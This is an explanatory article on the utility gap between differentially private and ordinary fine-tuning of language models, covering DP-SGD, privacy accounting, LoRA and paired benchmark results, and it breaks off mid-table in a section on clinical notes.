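# The utility gap between ordinary and differentially private fine-tuning of large language models

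## How differentially private fine-tuning works and what the utility gap compares

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a particular task, such as sorting a bank's complaints or drafting replies to a clinic's patients. These examples often contain personal information, which the model can memorise and later reproduce. Differential privacy (DP) limits this risk with a mathematical guarantee that any result of training is almost as likely whether or not any one record was in the data. The standard way to obtain this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each example's effect on the model and adds random noise to every update. Models fine-tuned with DP-SGD usually perform somewhat worse. The utility gap is the difference in performance between the privately fine-tuned model and the same model fine-tuned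 on the same data without privacy protection.

### The guarantee

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced DP in 2006 for statistical databases. Machine learning mostly uses a slightly looser version with two numbers, ε and δ, which together make up the privacy budget. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, worked from that version when they adapted DP-SGD to deep neural networks. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

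Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In fine-tuning, M is the whole training run and the result is the final weights, the numbers that make up the model. Either dataset can be the one with the extra record, so the inequality holds in both directions.

If δ is zero, adding or removing one record can make a given result at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 2,981 times at ε = 8. Papers label ordinary training ε = ∞, meaning there is no limit. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. With δ still at zero, seeing the model can raise their confidence to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, by a formula in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025).

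DP-SGD at ε = 8 protects records better than the 99.97% suggests. That figure is a ceiling for any procedure that meets the definition, and DP-SGD leaks much less than the worst of them. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an image classifier at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It considers an attacker who tries to tell which records were in the training data and wrongly flags 10% of those that weren't. Based on ε and δ alone, the attacker could catch up to 99.95% of the records that were in the data, but a full analysis of the DP-SGD run lowers that limit to 61%. For ε = 1 at the same δ, the paper's conversion gives a limit of about 16%, compared with 10% for blind guessing.

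The acceptable size of ε is a matter of convention. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a Google guide for practitioners, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and say that a model with a larger ε needs other evidence of privacy before release. They concede that the middle tier might seem dubious from a strict point of view, since ε = 10 lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of 22,026.

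The other number, δ, is a small allowance for failure. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability δ, which would expose about δn records in a dataset of n. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend a δ well below 1/n, although DP-SGD does not fail this way. The choice of δ also matters when comparing papers. Gomez and colleagues show that ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that whoever reports a guarantee can choose δ to get a smaller ε.

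### The privacy unit

The definition protects "one record" but leaves open what counts as a record, a choice known as the privacy unit. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, one of the early successes with private fine-tuning, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) use a single training example as the unit: a sentence with its label, a table entry with the text that describes it, or a dialogue history with the reply. If one customer wrote forty of the dialogues, the stated ε applies to each dialogue separately, and the guarantee for the customer is much weaker.

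A per-example guarantee protects users who contribute several examples more weakly. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example, where each user contributes up to 20 examples. A standard conversion gives a per-user guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which offers almost no protection. The paper's advice on how small ε should be assumes that the privacy unit is a whole user, or that each user contributes at most one example.

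The unit of protection is harder to define for running text, which has no natural examples. Software cuts the text into sequences of a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and basic DP-SGD protects one such sequence. Sequence lengths of 32 and 128 tokens therefore give quite different protection at the same ε, even though engineers may have chosen the length for speed. The guarantee can also be defined in terms of either adding or removing a record or replacing it with another; at equal ε, the replacement version is roughly twice as strong. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study based on expert interviews about a possible privacy label, lists the unit of protection as one of nine kinds of information the label would need to carry.

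### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which DP-SGD modifies. For each example, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, each showing how the model's error would change if that weight moved a little. Stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error.

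1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the N records enters with the same probability q, the sampling rate, independently of the others. The batch therefore varies in size around an average of B = qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average, which is much cheaper to get.
3. Clip. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the clipping norm, shrink it to length C. Leave shorter gradients alone.
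4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate and update the weights.

Steps 3 and 5 depend on each other. Clipping ensures that no example can shift the sum by more than C, and noise on the scale of C then hides a shift of that size. Without clipping, a single unusual example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, which no fixed amount of noise would hide.

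A model with two weights and a batch of three examples is enough to see both effects. In this example, the clipping norm and the noise multiplier are each 1.

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| Average: (1.2, 1.43) | 1.87 | Average: (0.4, 0.37) |

Before clipping, the example with gradient (3, 4) dominates the average. After clipping, it contributes the same amount as the example with gradient (0.6, 0.8). Clipping shrinks the average to less than a third of its length and turns it by seven or eight degrees. The added noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the sum, or 0.33 per coordinate on the average. This is nearly as large as the clipped average's coordinates, 0.4 and 0.37, so the noise flips the sign of a given coordinate in roughly one draw out of eight.

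If the batch instead holds 300 examples, 100 of each kind, the clipped average is still (0.4, 0.37), but the noise on it falls to 0.0033 per coordinate, about 1% of the signal. Larger batches reduce this noise but not the bias that clipping introduces.

The quantity that fell from 0.33 to 0.0033 is the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size when the clipping norm is 1. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) prefer this ratio to the noise multiplier as a guide to how well a model will learn, although the noise multiplier governs privacy. Li and colleagues use a related quantity, the effective noise multiplier σN/B, which is the noise-batch ratio times the size of the dataset. A real model has millions or billions of weights rather than two, and each weight that training updates receives its own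 noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the size of the model. The mathematics later on addresses whether this harms large models.

### Adding up the cost over many steps

Each training step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and a run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Privacy accounting combines the privacy loss from all of them into a single privacy budget. For a fixed δ, this budget depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The clipping norm doesn't affect it, because the noise scales in proportion to the norm.

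The crudest way to calculate a run's total privacy loss is to add up the ε of every step. This greatly overstates the loss, since the noise is fresh each time and the steps rarely all reach their worst-case loss together. Much of the progress in the field has come from better ways of calculating the total. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which gives ε ≈ 1.26 for 10,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, with a million records, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1, a more recent method gives ε = 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62, about eight times as much, after a hundred passes. Developers usually choose the budget, the batch size and the number of steps first, then solve for the noise multiplier. These calculations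 are valid only if the run draws its batches in the way the accounting assumes, which many real runs do not.

Part of a record's protection comes from the fact that nobody knows which steps used it, and larger batches weaken that protection. Doubling the batch doubles the sampling rate, so each record is used twice as often and the noise multiplier has to rise to keep ε the same. With the number of steps fixed and the batch still small relative to the dataset, the multiplier rises very little, so the ratio of noise to batch size falls almost in inverse proportion to the batch size. Ponomareva and colleagues put the point beyond which larger batches help little at about N√(ε/T) examples, where N is the number of records in the dataset and T is the number of steps. For ten million records and 10,000 steps, that means batches of about 100,000 at ε = 1 and about 280,000 at ε = 8.

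Increasing the batch size while keeping the number of steps fixed also requires more computation. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed instead, a batch k times larger means k times fewer steps. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) gives the rule that equal privacy then requires a noise multiplier about √k times larger, so the noise-batch ratio falls only by a factor of about √k.

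Most work on language models replaces plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to give each weight its own step size. DP-Adam makes the same substitution in DP-SGD. It samples, clips, adds noise and averages as DP-SGD does, then passes the noisy average to Adam. The privacy guarantee is the same because any further calculation on a private output is also private, as long as it doesn't use the original data again.

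### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Almost everyone who needs a useful private language model starts with one that has already been trained on a large body of general text, with no privacy guarantee. This public pretraining supplies most of what the model knows about language before it is trained on any sensitive records. Pretraining can also make a large difference for image models. Gomez and colleagues reproduce published results on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, at ε = 8. A network trained privately from scratch reached 32.4% accuracy, while one pretrained on a separate image collection reached 86.7%. In the second case, the guarantee covers only the records used after pretraining. Publicly available text can contain private information too, and DP fine-tuning does not protect the people in it.

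Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on data for the task. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining; Li and colleagues used datasets of tens to hundreds of thousands of examples. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models to classify sentences, and GPT-2 to generate text. Much of the evidence on the utility gap comes from these model families, which are far smaller than the models in wide use in December 2026, so the measured gap may not hold for larger models. Organisations with sensitive data often fine-tune openly available models on their own machines, since law or contract may forbid them to send the data to an outside provider.

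LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps a language model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Most of the original weights are in large matrices, and to a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V, so the layer computes with W + UV. A 1,024 by 1,024 W holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 8 (the narrow dimension of U and V), U and V together hold 16,384, about 1.6% as many. In a private run, clipping and noise then apply only to the gradients of those 16,384 numbers. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *DP-SelFT* that this kind of restriction gives a better trade-off between privacy and utility than privately training all the weights, but that the remaining gap is still substantial.

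### A fair comparison

The utility gap is the difference in performance between an ordinary training run and a differentially private one, so its size depends on both. A fair comparison uses the same pretrained model, training records, and test set for both runs, tunes each run properly, and otherwise changes only the privacy.

*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reports that RoBERTa-Large scored 87.8% at ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without privacy on MNLI, a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gap is 2.4 percentage points, or 2.7% of the non-private score; papers report it both ways. On DART, a task of turning tables into text, the abstract gives private scores for four sizes of GPT-2, from 38.5 for the smallest to 43.8 for the largest, but only one non-private score, 48.1. Larger models also do better without privacy,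 so the 9.6 points between 38.5 and 48.1 probably include an effect of model size and are not a utility gap in the sense used here.

Comparisons of private and ordinary fine-tuning most easily go wrong in hyperparameter tuning. Li and colleagues found that a private run can perform anywhere from near-random to near the state of the art, depending on settings such as batch size, learning rate and clipping norm. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to use small batches and small learning rates, while their best private runs on a table-to-text task used large values of both. Copying the ordinary settings into a private run therefore produces a gap that is partly due to bad tuning. Tuning the non-private baseline poorly makes the gap look smaller than it is.

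Each hyperparameter trial on the sensitive data also leaks some information about it. Ponomareva and colleagues ask researchers to say whether their ε covers those trials or only the final run. Li and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on one task and used the same settings for the others.

The baseline can also be ambiguous. The label "ε = ∞" could describe a run that clips gradients but adds no noise, since that run has no finite ε. But clipping alone changes training, and the baseline for the utility gap is ordinary fine-tuning, which uses neither clipping nor noise.

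### Measures of utility

Accuracy is the share of test items that the model labels correctly. It needs to be compared with chance, because guessing on a three-way task like MNLI gets about a third of the items right.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four equally likely options.

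BLEU and ROUGE compare generated text with a human-written reference, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

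*Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) lists a perplexity of 2.26, a BLEU score of 64.64 and a ROUGE-L score of 68.97 for GPT-2-large privately fine-tuned at ε = 8. The task, E2E, is to turn short tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. BLEU and ROUGE measure only how much wording a sentence shares with reference sentences, so a sentence that puts the restaurant in the wrong part of town can score almost as well as a correct one.

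## The gap on standard benchmarks

Published gaps on standard benchmarks range from about one percentage point when classifying film reviews as positive or negative to more than double the perplexity when predicting newspaper text. The two runs used similar privacy budgets (ε = 6.7 and ε = 5), so the difference between their results comes mostly from the model, task, metric and tuning.

### The 2021 results

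Private training of language models had a poor record before October 2021. Li and colleagues describe the earlier privately trained models as either far less accurate than ordinary ones or so weakly protected that the privacy guarantee was meaningless. One group had fine-tuned BERT with an ε of about 100 or more.

Two papers that month did much better. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* covers MNLI and three other classification tasks: SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same thing), and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, averaged 90.3% on the four tasks after private fine-tuning with LoRA at ε = 6.7, against 93.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The best earlier private average was 83.9%, from a smaller model at ε = 8. The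 3.1-point gap looked small by comparison, and the paper concludes that private models approach non-private ones.

The gap looks larger when measured as the relative increase in errors. The private model makes about a quarter more errors than the ordinary one on MNLI (12.2% of answers wrong, compared with 9.8%), 31% more on SST-2, 62% more on QQP and 74% more on QNLI. A bank sorting a million complaints would care more about these extra errors than about average accuracy.

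The same paper tested text generation with GPT-2-Large. On E2E, the restaurant task, the private model scored a ROUGE-L of 67.8 and the ordinary one 72.0. On DART, which is harder and covers many subjects, the private model scored a BLEU of 43.1 and the ordinary one 47.5. The gap on DART was somewhat smaller for larger versions of GPT-2.

Li and colleagues trained their own non-private versions for comparison. The smallest GPT-2 scored a BLEU of 63.2 on E2E at ε = 8 and 69.5 without privacy. They also used Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. Their best private model on it was DialoGPT-medium, a relative of GPT-2 pretrained on online conversations, with a perplexity of 16.79 at ε = 8 (lower is better). The winner of ConvAI2, a public competition in this kind of conversation, had a perplexity of 17.51 without privacy.

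Results like this one led them to write that some private models outperform strong non-private baselines. The comparison with ConvAI2 shows progress, but it is of little use for measuring the utility gap, because the systems differ in model as well as privacy. Without privacy, DialoGPT-medium itself reaches 14.28.

### Why private models came so close

Pretraining closed most of the gap on E2E. Li and colleagues also trained a network of GPT-2's design on E2E from scratch. Its BLEU score was 24.2 at ε = 8 and 65.7 without privacy, a gap of 41 points. Starting from the pretrained weights cut the gap to 6 points. A model that already writes fluent English only has to learn what a restaurant description looks like, and it can apparently learn that from noisy gradients.

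The large batches and learning rates that suit private training also helped. With them, GPT-2 reached a BLEU score of about 62 on E2E at ε = 3, considerably higher than with the usual small values.

A third improvement came from making the task resemble pretraining. The usual way to build a classifier is to attach a new, untrained layer to the model and train it to output a label. Li and colleagues instead added "It is [MASK]." after each film review and had the model fill the gap with either "awesome" or "terrible". RoBERTa models learn to fill such gaps during pretraining. On SST-2 at ε = 8, this raised the private accuracy of RoBERTa-Base from 85.9% to 92.1%. On MNLI, which has about six times as many training examples, it made no difference.

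Choosing better label words to fill in the blank added one to two points to private accuracy on SST-2 but made no statistically significant difference to ordinary fine-tuning. Changes like this shrink the gap because they raise private accuracy more than ordinary accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results show a larger gap when the model has to predict free text. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (Kunwar et al., 2026) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the Enron corpus, a collection of company emails released during the Enron investigation, and on Penn Treebank, a set of Wall Street Journal articles. With all weights trainable, perplexity on Enron was 14.31 without privacy, 24.92 at ε = 5 and 28.81 at ε = 0.5. On Penn Treebank it was 19.75 without privacy and 47.79 at ε = 5, which means the ordinary model gave the correct next token a probability of about 5% on geometric average, and the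 private model about 2%.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on reasoning. Its experiments use reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights already trained to follow instructions. The model writes eight answers to each training problem, a program checks each final answer, and the update favours the answers that pass. The privacy unit is one problem and its reference answer. To protect it, the method combines the eight answers into a single gradient, clips it once, and adds noise as DP-SGD does.

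At ε = 8, the private model solved 51.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 52.1% for non-private runs. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 74.3% and 75.4%. The gap was much wider on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where the private model scored 71.5% and non-private runs scored 77.3%.

Only the CommonsenseQA comparison uses the same settings and random seeds for the private and non-private runs. The non-private scores on the two maths tests come from earlier single runs with a larger LoRA rank, a much smaller learning rate and many more updates. Scores from such runs can differ by as much as the gap between private and non-private training. The non-private MATH score varied between 51.4% and 52.7% during training, and the private score falls within that range.

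Many papers on newer models compare private methods only with each other, so they don't show the gap to ordinary fine-tuning. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with seven private baselines on GPT-2, two Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion weights, and Mistral-7B. This ranks the private methods, but the best of them could trail ordinary fine-tuning by 2% or by 50%. Papers that report both private and ordinary results seem to be even rarer for instruction following and code.

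### The paired scores

The gap in the last column is how much worse the private model scores, so for perplexity it is the private score minus the non-private one. Scores in the LoRA rows for Enron and Penn Treebank are averages over eight LoRA ranks.

| Source | Model | Task and metric | ε | Private | Non-private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* | RoBERTa-Large | SST-2, accuracy | 6.7 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 1.1 |
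| | RoBERTa-Large | MNLI, accuracy | 6.7 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| | RoBERTa-Large | QNLI, accuracy | 6.7 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 3.9 |
| | RoBERTa-Large | QQP, accuracy | 6.7 | 87.4 | 92.2 | 4.8 |
| | GPT-2-Large | E2E, ROUGE-L | 6.0 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| | GPT-2-Large | DART, BLEU | 6.8 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 | E2E, BLEU | 8 | 63.2 | 69.5 | 6.3 |
| | GPT-2 | DART, ROUGE-L | 8 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 2.1 |
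| | DialoGPT-medium | Persona-Chat, perplexity | 8 | 16.79 | 14.28 | 2.51 |
| Kunwar and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights | Enron, perplexity | 5 | 24.92 | 14.31 | 10.61 |
| | GPT-2, LoRA | Enron, perplexity | 5 | 26.44 | 18.79 | 7.65 |
| | GPT-2, all weights | Penn Treebank, perplexity | 5 | 47.79 | 19.75 | 28.04 |
| | GPT-2, LoRA | Penn Treebank, perplexity | 5 | 53.81 | 28.86 | 24.95 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH, accuracy | 8 | 51.57 | 52.12 | 0.55 |
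| | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K, accuracy | 8 | 74.34 | 75.36 | 1.02 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 8 | 71.46 | 77.27 | 5.81 |

All of these models have at most 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than the models in wide use in December 2026. The values of ε are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues' ε = 8 comes from an older accounting method. A tighter method gives about 7.2 on MNLI and 6.7 on SST-2 for the same kind of run.

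### Easy tasks and tasks with little left to learn

A small gap can mean that private training works well or that fine-tuning added little. On MATH, the Qwen model solved 49.1% of the test problems before any fine-tuning, only 3 points less than after non-private fine-tuning. Skipping fine-tuning would therefore protect the private data perfectly and still leave only a small gap.

One measure of the gap is the private model's gain over the starting model, divided by the ordinary model's gain. Zhao and colleagues report 85% on MATH, 90% on GSM8K and 45% on CommonsenseQA, where ordinary training gained 10.5 points and private training gained 4.7. They suggest that noise shortens each useful step, which matters little when the model has a short way to go and more when it has a long way. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

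Private supervised fine-tuning, the more common method, did not help on maths. After training on worked solutions at ε = 8, the model scored 0.4 points below its starting point on MATH and 0.5 below on GSM8K, differences small enough to be due to chance. The same procedure raised its score on CommonsenseQA by 5 points, where each training target was a four-token statement of the right answer. Zhao and colleagues think the length of the target matters because most of the tokens in a worked solution belong to the derivation, so the final answer gets only a small share of a gradient that clipping has already capped.

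Sha and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of an easy task with a hard one. Both SST-2 and SST-5 involve classifying the sentiment of a sentence, but SST-2 has two labels and SST-5 has five. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large privately on 1,024 examples of each. With LoRA, tightening ε from 10 to 1 lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 92.8% on SST-2 and from 50.9% to 41.3% on SST-5. The drop on MNLI was in between, from 81.2% to 74.6%. All these runs were private, so the drops measure sensitivity to the privacy budget and give only indirect evidence of the full gap.

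A task's difficulty doesn't reliably predict the gap, though. MNLI is the hardest of the four classification tasks for ordinary RoBERTa-Large, yet QNLI and QQP have wider gaps. How much the model learned about a task during pretraining probably matters as much as the accuracy it can eventually reach.

In a separate experiment, Kunwar and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a third of the Enron emails without privacy, then fine-tuned it on another third with LoRA. The gap at ε = 5 was 3.3 points of perplexity, less than half of the 7.7 in the table. But perplexity with privacy was 20.72 at ε = 0.5 and 20.71 at ε = 5. A tenfold looser budget would normally help a model that is learning, so the model probably learned almost nothing in the private phase. The gap shrank because the model had already learned most of what it needed from similar emails without privacy.

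### The number of training examples

A larger training set allows less noise for the same privacy guarantee. The RoBERTa-Large runs all used batches of 2,000 and 20 passes through the data. MNLI has about 392,000 training examples and SST-2 about 67,000, so each MNLI batch is a much smaller fraction of its dataset. At ε = 1, the noise multiplier was therefore 1.88 for MNLI and 3.63 for SST-2. The model also received about 3,900 updates on MNLI, compared with 670 on SST-2.

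The results mostly fit an explanation based on data size. Tightening ε from 6.7 to 1 lowered scores by 1.0 point on MNLI and 2.2 on SST-2. But it also lowered them by 2.2 points on QQP, which has 364,000 examples and the same noise multiplier as MNLI, so data size evidently isn't the only reason for the differences between tasks.

Private accuracy is much lower with very few examples. Sha and colleagues reached 81.2% on MNLI at ε = 10 with 1,024 examples, while the same model, also fine-tuned with LoRA, reached 87.8% at the tighter ε = 6.7 on the full dataset. The 6.6-point drop does not measure how much the gap widens, because the set-ups differ in other ways, including batch size, and ordinary fine-tuning would also lose accuracy on 1,024 examples.

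### The choice of metric

The measured gap between the same two models can vary widely with the metric a paper reports. For the smallest GPT-2 on E2E at ε = 8, the private model scores 7% lower than the non-private one on ROUGE-L and 9% lower on BLEU. The gap is 13% on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, and 21% on CIDEr, which gives more weight to uncommon phrases.

In the other 2021 paper, the privately trained GPT-2-Large scores 3% to 6% lower than the ordinary model on all of these metrics on E2E. Its drop in CIDEr is similar to the others, so these results don't suggest that private training mainly loses uncommon wording. Its perplexity, however, is 26% higher than the ordinary model's.

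Privacy can hurt one task more in perplexity and another more in word overlap. For GPT-2-Large, it raised perplexity by 26% on E2E and 7% on DART, but lowered BLEU by 5% on E2E and 9% on DART. Neither metric measures whether the generated sentences are true.

The gap may be smaller in human ratings than in perplexity or F1, which measures word overlap with the reference reply. For DialoGPT-medium on Persona-Chat, perplexity was 18% higher and F1 9% lower with private fine-tuning at ε = 8 than with ordinary fine-tuning. Raters gave the private model's replies 3.09 and the ordinary model's 3.26, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. They gave human-written replies 3.74.

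The measured gap also depends on how answers are scored. The strict scorer on CommonsenseQA recognised an answer in only 64% of the starting model's responses, partly because the model discussed several options before choosing one. Under that scorer, private training kept 79% of the gain from ordinary training. Under a more forgiving scorer, which reads the last answer the model states, it kept 45%. Much of the gain under the strict scorer came from the model learning to present its answer in the expected form, which private training taught easily.

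Another weakness of metrics that average over every token is that they count tokens a model cannot predict, such as a stranger's order number. Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on simulated customer-service conversations full of names, phone numbers and order numbers, and measured utility only on the other tokens. Judged by loss over all tokens, the best point to stop for Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B was the second pass through the data. Judged by loss on the predictable tokens, it was the sixth, fifth and sixth pass, respectively. A study that uses loss over all tokens to decide when to stop its ordinary run could therefore stop too early and understate the gap on the text that people would want the model to write.

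### The tuning of each run

The gap varies most with how well the private and ordinary runs were set up. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* first reported that training all the weights of RoBERTa-Base privately gave 53.1% accuracy on MNLI, 34.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning. With Li and colleagues' settings, which use more precise arithmetic and larger batches for larger datasets, the same approach reached 83.2% at nearly the same ε, reducing the gap to 4.4 points.

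The better settings also improved the LoRA runs, raising RoBERTa-Large from 87.8% to 89.0% on MNLI. The non-private score did not change, because the paper had copied it from earlier publications. There are two such scores, 90.2% for training all the weights and 90.6% for LoRA. The gap for the same model, task and ε can therefore range from 1.2 to 2.8 points, depending on which scores are compared.

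Even when the private and non-private runs use the same code, the comparison may be unfair because the settings may suit only one of them. Kunwar and colleagues got their non-private scores by switching off privacy in the private pipeline, which used batches of 32. That size is normal for ordinary fine-tuning but very small for private training, where Li and colleagues used 512 or 1,024 on E2E, so the gaps Kunwar and colleagues report are probably too wide. On CommonsenseQA, Zhao and colleagues gave the non-private run the settings of the private one. A properly tuned non-private run might score higher, so their 5.8-point gap may be too small.

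The choice of which parameters to train can also matter much more with privacy than without it, so non-private scores can be a poor guide to choosing a method. Prefix-tuning freezes the model's weights and trains a short series of vectors placed before the input. In Li and colleagues' tests on E2E, it scored a BLEU of 68.8 without privacy, close to the 69.5 from full fine-tuning. At ε = 8 it scored 49.3, about 14 points below full fine-tuning's 63.2. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) also finds severe utility losses with prefix-tuning, and better trade-offs between privacy and utility with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

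The gap on Enron depends on the baseline. Private LoRA's perplexity is 7.7 points higher than ordinary LoRA's, which isolates the effect of privacy on that method. But a company with no privacy constraint could train all the weights and get a perplexity of 14.31, so it gives up 12.1 points by using private LoRA instead.

Comparing an ordinary run with a private one shows only the total gap, even when both are well tuned. Private training adds both clipping and noise, and good private settings usually change the batch size and learning rate as well. The 2.4 points that RoBERTa-Large loses on MNLI could come from clipping that turned the updates in the wrong direction or from noise that drowned them out. To separate these effects, researchers have to repeat the training with clipping but no noise, and then change the noise and the batch size one at a time.

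## The gap on specialist data and with user-level protection

The text that organisations most want to protect, such as medical notes and private messages, may look much less like the public web text used in pretraining than film reviews and restaurant descriptions do. One person may also have written hundreds of these texts, and protecting that person takes more noise than protecting each text separately. Both differences probably widen the utility gap, but few studies measure it with a matched non-private run.

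### Overlap between benchmarks and pretraining text

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that the usual benchmarks probably overstate the value of public pretraining. Classifying film reviews doesn't require privacy, so a benchmark like SST-2 is useful here only as a stand-in for sensitive data. It serves that purpose poorly if its "private" examples come from the same kind of source as the pretraining data, because the model then has little left to learn from them.

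Tramèr and colleagues' clearest example is CIFAR-10, an image dataset often used to test private training. Its ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, are all in ImageNet, on which many researchers pretrain. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning, compared with about 99% for the best models. It uses no private data, so its ε is zero. Tramèr and colleagues put both of the 2021 language-model papers in the same category, because their models were pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on other web text.

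Removing duplicates does not solve this problem, because a model trained on thousands of film reviews has learned how people praise and criticize films, even if none of the test reviews were among them.

Whether the problem matters depends on how well public data represents sensitive data. Tramèr and colleagues describe two possibilities. In "Transfermania", public data represents sensitive tasks well, and a public model needs little or no private fine-tuning. In "Privacyland", public data represents them poorly, and pretraining helps little. The gap would then look more like the one on E2E for a network trained from scratch, which lost 41 BLEU points with private training, compared with 6 for the pretrained model. As evidence that Privacyland is possible, they cite an image model that scored 59.6% on a medical image test without fine-tuning, only slightly better than guessing.

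*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) replies that overlap in topics and phrasing is normal, because new text rarely has novel grammar or meaning. A hospital's discharge summaries, for example, are mostly ordinary sentences. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review, concludes that large language models still seem to perform well after fine-tuning on private data unlike their pretraining text. But even with a good private score, the gap could still be wide if ordinary fine-tuning would have scored much better.

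In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues discuss an experiment, partly inspired by their argument, in which researchers pretrained image models on general photographs and fine-tuned them privately on medical images, including chest X-rays. The private models came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues count this as evidence for Transfermania, but note that the experiment covers only a few pairs of datasets. It also does not involve text.

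Exact or near-exact copies are easier to deal with. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, removed all near-duplicates of the fine-tuning text from their pretraining data, then every page from the websites the text came from. This cut the collection from 364.6 million documents to 325.9 million. They wanted to avoid underestimating the benefit of private fine-tuning, since a model improves less when fine-tuned on text that was already in its pretraining data. Overlap can also make the utility gap look too small, as in Kunwar and colleagues' test on two parts of the Enron emails.

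### Clinical notes

Clinical text is the standard example of data that needs protection, but Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, found only a few earlier studies of private fine-tuning on it. One of these fine-tuned GPT-2 at a single, very loose privacy budget of ε = 23.

Their own experiment used 1,304 clinical notes, with the patients' details replaced by realistic substitutes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to write a note from a list of key phrases. The two Llama models have seven and eight billion weights, more than the models in most paired comparisons but still small by the standards of December 2026.

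The table gives three measures of quality. Phrase coverage is the percentage of the requested phrases that appear in the generated note. Similarity compares numerical representations of the meaning of the generated note and the real one. BLEU-1 is BLEU computed only on single words.

| Model | Measure | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
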